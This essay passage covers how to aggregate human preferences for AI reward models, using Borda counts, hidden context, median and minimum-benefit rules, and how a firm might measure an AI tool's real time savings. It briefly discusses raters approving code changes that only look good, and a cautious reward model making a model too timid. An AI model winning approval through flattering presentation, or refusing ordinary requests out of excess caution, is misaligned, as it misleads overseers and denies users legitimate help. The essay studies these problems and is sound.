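People should also give their estimates before seeing their own timings. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that a prediction model's errors look smaller than they are if researchers test it on the data they used to build it. Similarly, someone who has just seen a measured saving of 12% is unlikely to report 30%, so the firm would underestimate how wrong its other staff's estimates are.

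The 12% has to come from a fair comparison, such as a small randomised trial like METR's. One person's result would be unreliable, but the firm needs only the average. The correction covers only the users' own time, so the firm has to measure reviewers' time separately.

### What a vote leaves out

An AI company choosing between two responses would like to know which one would do people more good. Raters usually tell it only which one they prefer. Suppose that 60% of raters gain 1 unit if the model gives response A instead of response B, and the other 40% lose 5 units. If they all vote for what is better for them, A wins by 60 to 40. But the average effect of choosing A is

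0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4

If the minority lost only 1 unit each, the average gain would be 0.2, but the votes would be the same. A reward model trained on those votes would therefore favour A equally in both cases.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. They imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the US pay for college. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This is slightly better for most users, but much worse for students who can't afford college without the grant. The hidden context here is the student's income. In other cases,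 it could be the instructions a rater was following, or information the rater had that wasn't in the reward model's input.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough data, a standard reward model ranks responses by *Borda count*, which is how often people prefer a response to a randomly chosen alternative. This ranking matches the average benefit under some conditions, for example if the hidden context is random error that affects every response in the same way. It may not match when one response matters far more to some people than to others. They also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

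*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a Borda count also depends on which responses the company compares. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B. The company then adds a third response that is almost identical to B but slightly clumsier, so everyone ranks it just below B. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for an average score of 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and the third response every time, for an average score of 0.7. B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This could easily happen, because language models often produce many versions of the same answer.

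Conitzer and colleagues recommend borrowing from social choice theory, which studies how groups can turn individual preferences into a joint decision. A company would identify the people its system affects and draw a representative sample of them, perhaps using methods developed for citizens' assemblies. Several of these people would rank each set of responses. Before training the reward model, the company would combine their rankings using a rule it had chosen deliberately.

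The choice of rule also affects whether people answer honestly. Suppose three people rate a response 3, 6 and 6 out of 10, so the average is 5. If the first person pretends to rate it 0, the average falls to 4, which is closer to what that person wanted. The median (the middle rating) stays at 6, so the first person gains nothing by exaggerating. But the median also ignores strong feelings that are sincere. In the earlier example, the median effect of choosing A is a gain of 1 unit, so A would win again.

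The main objection to counting strength of preference is that it is hard to compare between people. The average of −1.4 assumes that one unit means the same to everyone, and nobody can observe whether it does. Analyses of how much benefit a voting rule might lose, including those that Halpern and colleagues survey, often assume that everyone's values lie between 0 and 1. If a company stretched each person's values to fill that range, each member of the majority would gain 1 from A and each member of the minority would lose 1. The average effect would change from −1.4 to +0.2, so the company would choose A.

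Economists have good reasons to want such comparisons anyway. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a few reasonable conditions unless it lets one person decide everything. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way around this result is to use richer information about well-being, including how one person's compares with another's.

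A company could collect some of that information. Halpern and colleagues describe research suggesting that asking each rater for two comparisons, or for the best of three responses, can reveal much more than a single comparison. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. But these methods depend on assumptions about how people choose, and some people might answer slowly just because they read slowly. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

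Another option is to limit how much anyone can lose. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, tested this using the choices that 2,387 people had made between AI responses. They estimated each person's preferences and calculated how well different ways of combining them would serve each person. Standard pooled training left some people worse off than if the model had chosen responses at random, and so did a method designed to maximise the total benefit. Guaranteeing each person a minimum benefit prevented this but lowered the average benefit, and a stricter minimum lowered it further.

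A rule such as "nobody should do worse than with random responses" is attractive partly because it compares each person only with themselves. Someone still has to set the minimum, and Wojtowicz and colleagues leave open who should do so. They found that the extreme case, in which a nearly indifferent majority badly harms a small minority, didn't generally arise in this or three other sets of real choices. The Pell Grant example shows what voting can miss, but it may not be typical.

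### A firm deciding whether to keep a tool

Gains and losses are easier to compare between people at work, where many can be measured in hours. Suppose a firm has 400 people using an AI tool and must decide in six months whether to renew its licences.

| When | Who | What the firm asks or records |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Managers | What result would justify renewing, and how much time the tool saves their own team |
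| Start | All 400 users | What share of their time the tool saves, which tasks it suits, and how tiring the work is |
| Months 1–2 | A random 60 users | Time spent on each task, with chance deciding when they can use the tool |
| Months 1–2 | Recipients of those users' work | Minutes spent reading and correcting each piece, with or without AI |
| Month 3 | Expert graders | Whether a sample of unlabelled work is good enough to use |
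| Month 5 | Whoever keeps the fault records | Which faults people have found since, how serious they were, and when they came to light |
| Month 6 | Managers | What the staff did with the time they saved, and what it was worth |

The firm collects the users' estimates before it picks the 60, so that the timing doesn't affect their answers. Chan and colleagues suggest separately recording the time people spend directing AI, reviewing its output and debugging it. They also recommend noting whether someone found each fault during review, before release or afterwards. They warn that tracking time raises privacy concerns and misses mental effort, which is one reason to ask users how tired they are.

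Suppose the answers match the earlier example, and users report saving 28% while the corrected figure is 10%. If the relevant tasks would take 20 hours a week without the tool, each user saves 2 hours. Recipients lose 45 minutes a week for each user, which leaves a net saving of 1.25 hours. At $60 an hour for 48 weeks, the tool is worth $3,600 per user per year. The firm would have put the figure at about $16,000 if it had believed the self-reports and ignored the recipients' lost time. If the tool costs $1,500 per user, it is still worth keeping.

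But suppose the managers say that only half of the saved time went into anything the firm wanted. The users' 2 hours are then worth only 1 hour, the recipients still lose 45 minutes, and the tool is worth $720. The firm should cancel the licences or find better uses for the time. It could not have learned this from the timings or the users' estimates, so this decision depends on the managers' judgment.

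The firm should agree at the start what to do when its sources conflict:

- If users say that the tool saves time but the timings show no saving, the timings settle the question of time. The firm may still keep the tool if users find the work less tiring, but it should pay for it as it would for a comfortable chair, not as a replacement for staff.
- If users save time but recipients lose more, the firm can require shorter drafts or a written explanation with each piece of work, and then measure again for a month before deciding.
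- If expert graders reject work that managers like, the graders have to name the fault. The firm should act on their objection if the fault could harm a customer, and leave matters of style to the manager.
- If the likely range for the saving includes both profit and loss, the firm can renew for a few months and time more people.

Some of the 60 may refuse to work without the tool, as many developers did in METR's later trial. Replacing them with volunteers would undermine the correction. The firm could instead ask users how much money they would accept to give up the tool for a month. METR's respondents answered a hypothetical version of this question, and METR suggests making it real by withdrawing access with some probability. For example, the firm could make each person a random offer and, if it is at least as high as the price they named, pay them and withdraw the tool. Anyone who named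 an inflated price might miss a payment they would have gladly taken. This would measure only what the tool is worth to the user, so METR suggests asking employers for their price too.

This design would also test METR's advice about whom to survey. Managers estimate their teams' savings at the start, users estimate their own, and the firm then measures the effect on the same kinds of work. If the managers' estimates are closer to the measured effect, the firm can rely on managers more in the next evaluation and time fewer people.

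### An AI company choosing training feedback

An AI company training a model to write code, answer medical questions and give personal advice should choose different judges for each task, depending on how anyone could tell that an answer was bad.

For code, the company runs automated tests and asks hired raters to judge a large number of changes. It also pays people who maintain the projects to examine a random sample with the full codebase in front of them. Suppose the raters approve 70% of all the changes. In the sample, they approve 72% and the maintainers approve 48%. The same correction as before gives

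70 + (48 − 72) = 46

so the maintainers would probably accept about 46% of all the changes. This shows the company how much its ratings flatter the model, but not which changes are bad. It therefore has to look for what the wrongly approved changes have in common, such as a tidy summary, and get more of the maintainers' verdicts on changes like those for training.

For medical questions, clinicians write criteria for a good answer. They also read some answers without using the criteria, to catch mistakes the criteria miss. For personal advice, the company recruits people who resemble its users, including people from groups that might have unusual needs. Several people judge each pair of responses, and each person judges more than one pair. With their consent, the company records relevant facts about them, such as whether they have a low income, to check whether one group is repeatedly outvoted.

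Before releasing a model, a company should test it with people whose ratings it did not use in training. It shouldn't rely on the same kind of ratings it trained the model on, as OpenAI partly did with the GPT-4o update. A month or two after release, the company should ask a sample of users how the model's advice turned out, and ask the people who received work made with the model whether they could use it.

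When judges disagree about a fact, the company should look up the answer or run the code, not take a vote. If they disagree because they guessed differently about missing information, the company should supply it and ask them again. In real use, the model could learn to ask the user for the missing information.

Disagreements about values need different treatment, because averaging can hide them. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single score. The company can treat a wide range as a sign that people may be judging the response by different standards. They tested this on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. A standard reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one for 25% of a set of prompts designed to make a chatbot misbehave. A model that predicted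 a range, and scored each response by the low end, did so for 13%. It recognised helpful answers to ordinary questions almost as well as the standard model (66%, compared with 68%).

This caution suits dangerous requests, but it could make a model too timid when people differ only in taste. In those cases, the company can let users choose, or train the model to offer more than one answer, as Conitzer and colleagues suggest. If one group would lose heavily, the company should set a limit on that loss that a majority can't override, and publish who set it and why. The college chatbot could ask students whether they need help paying for college, which would take the majority a few seconds to answer.
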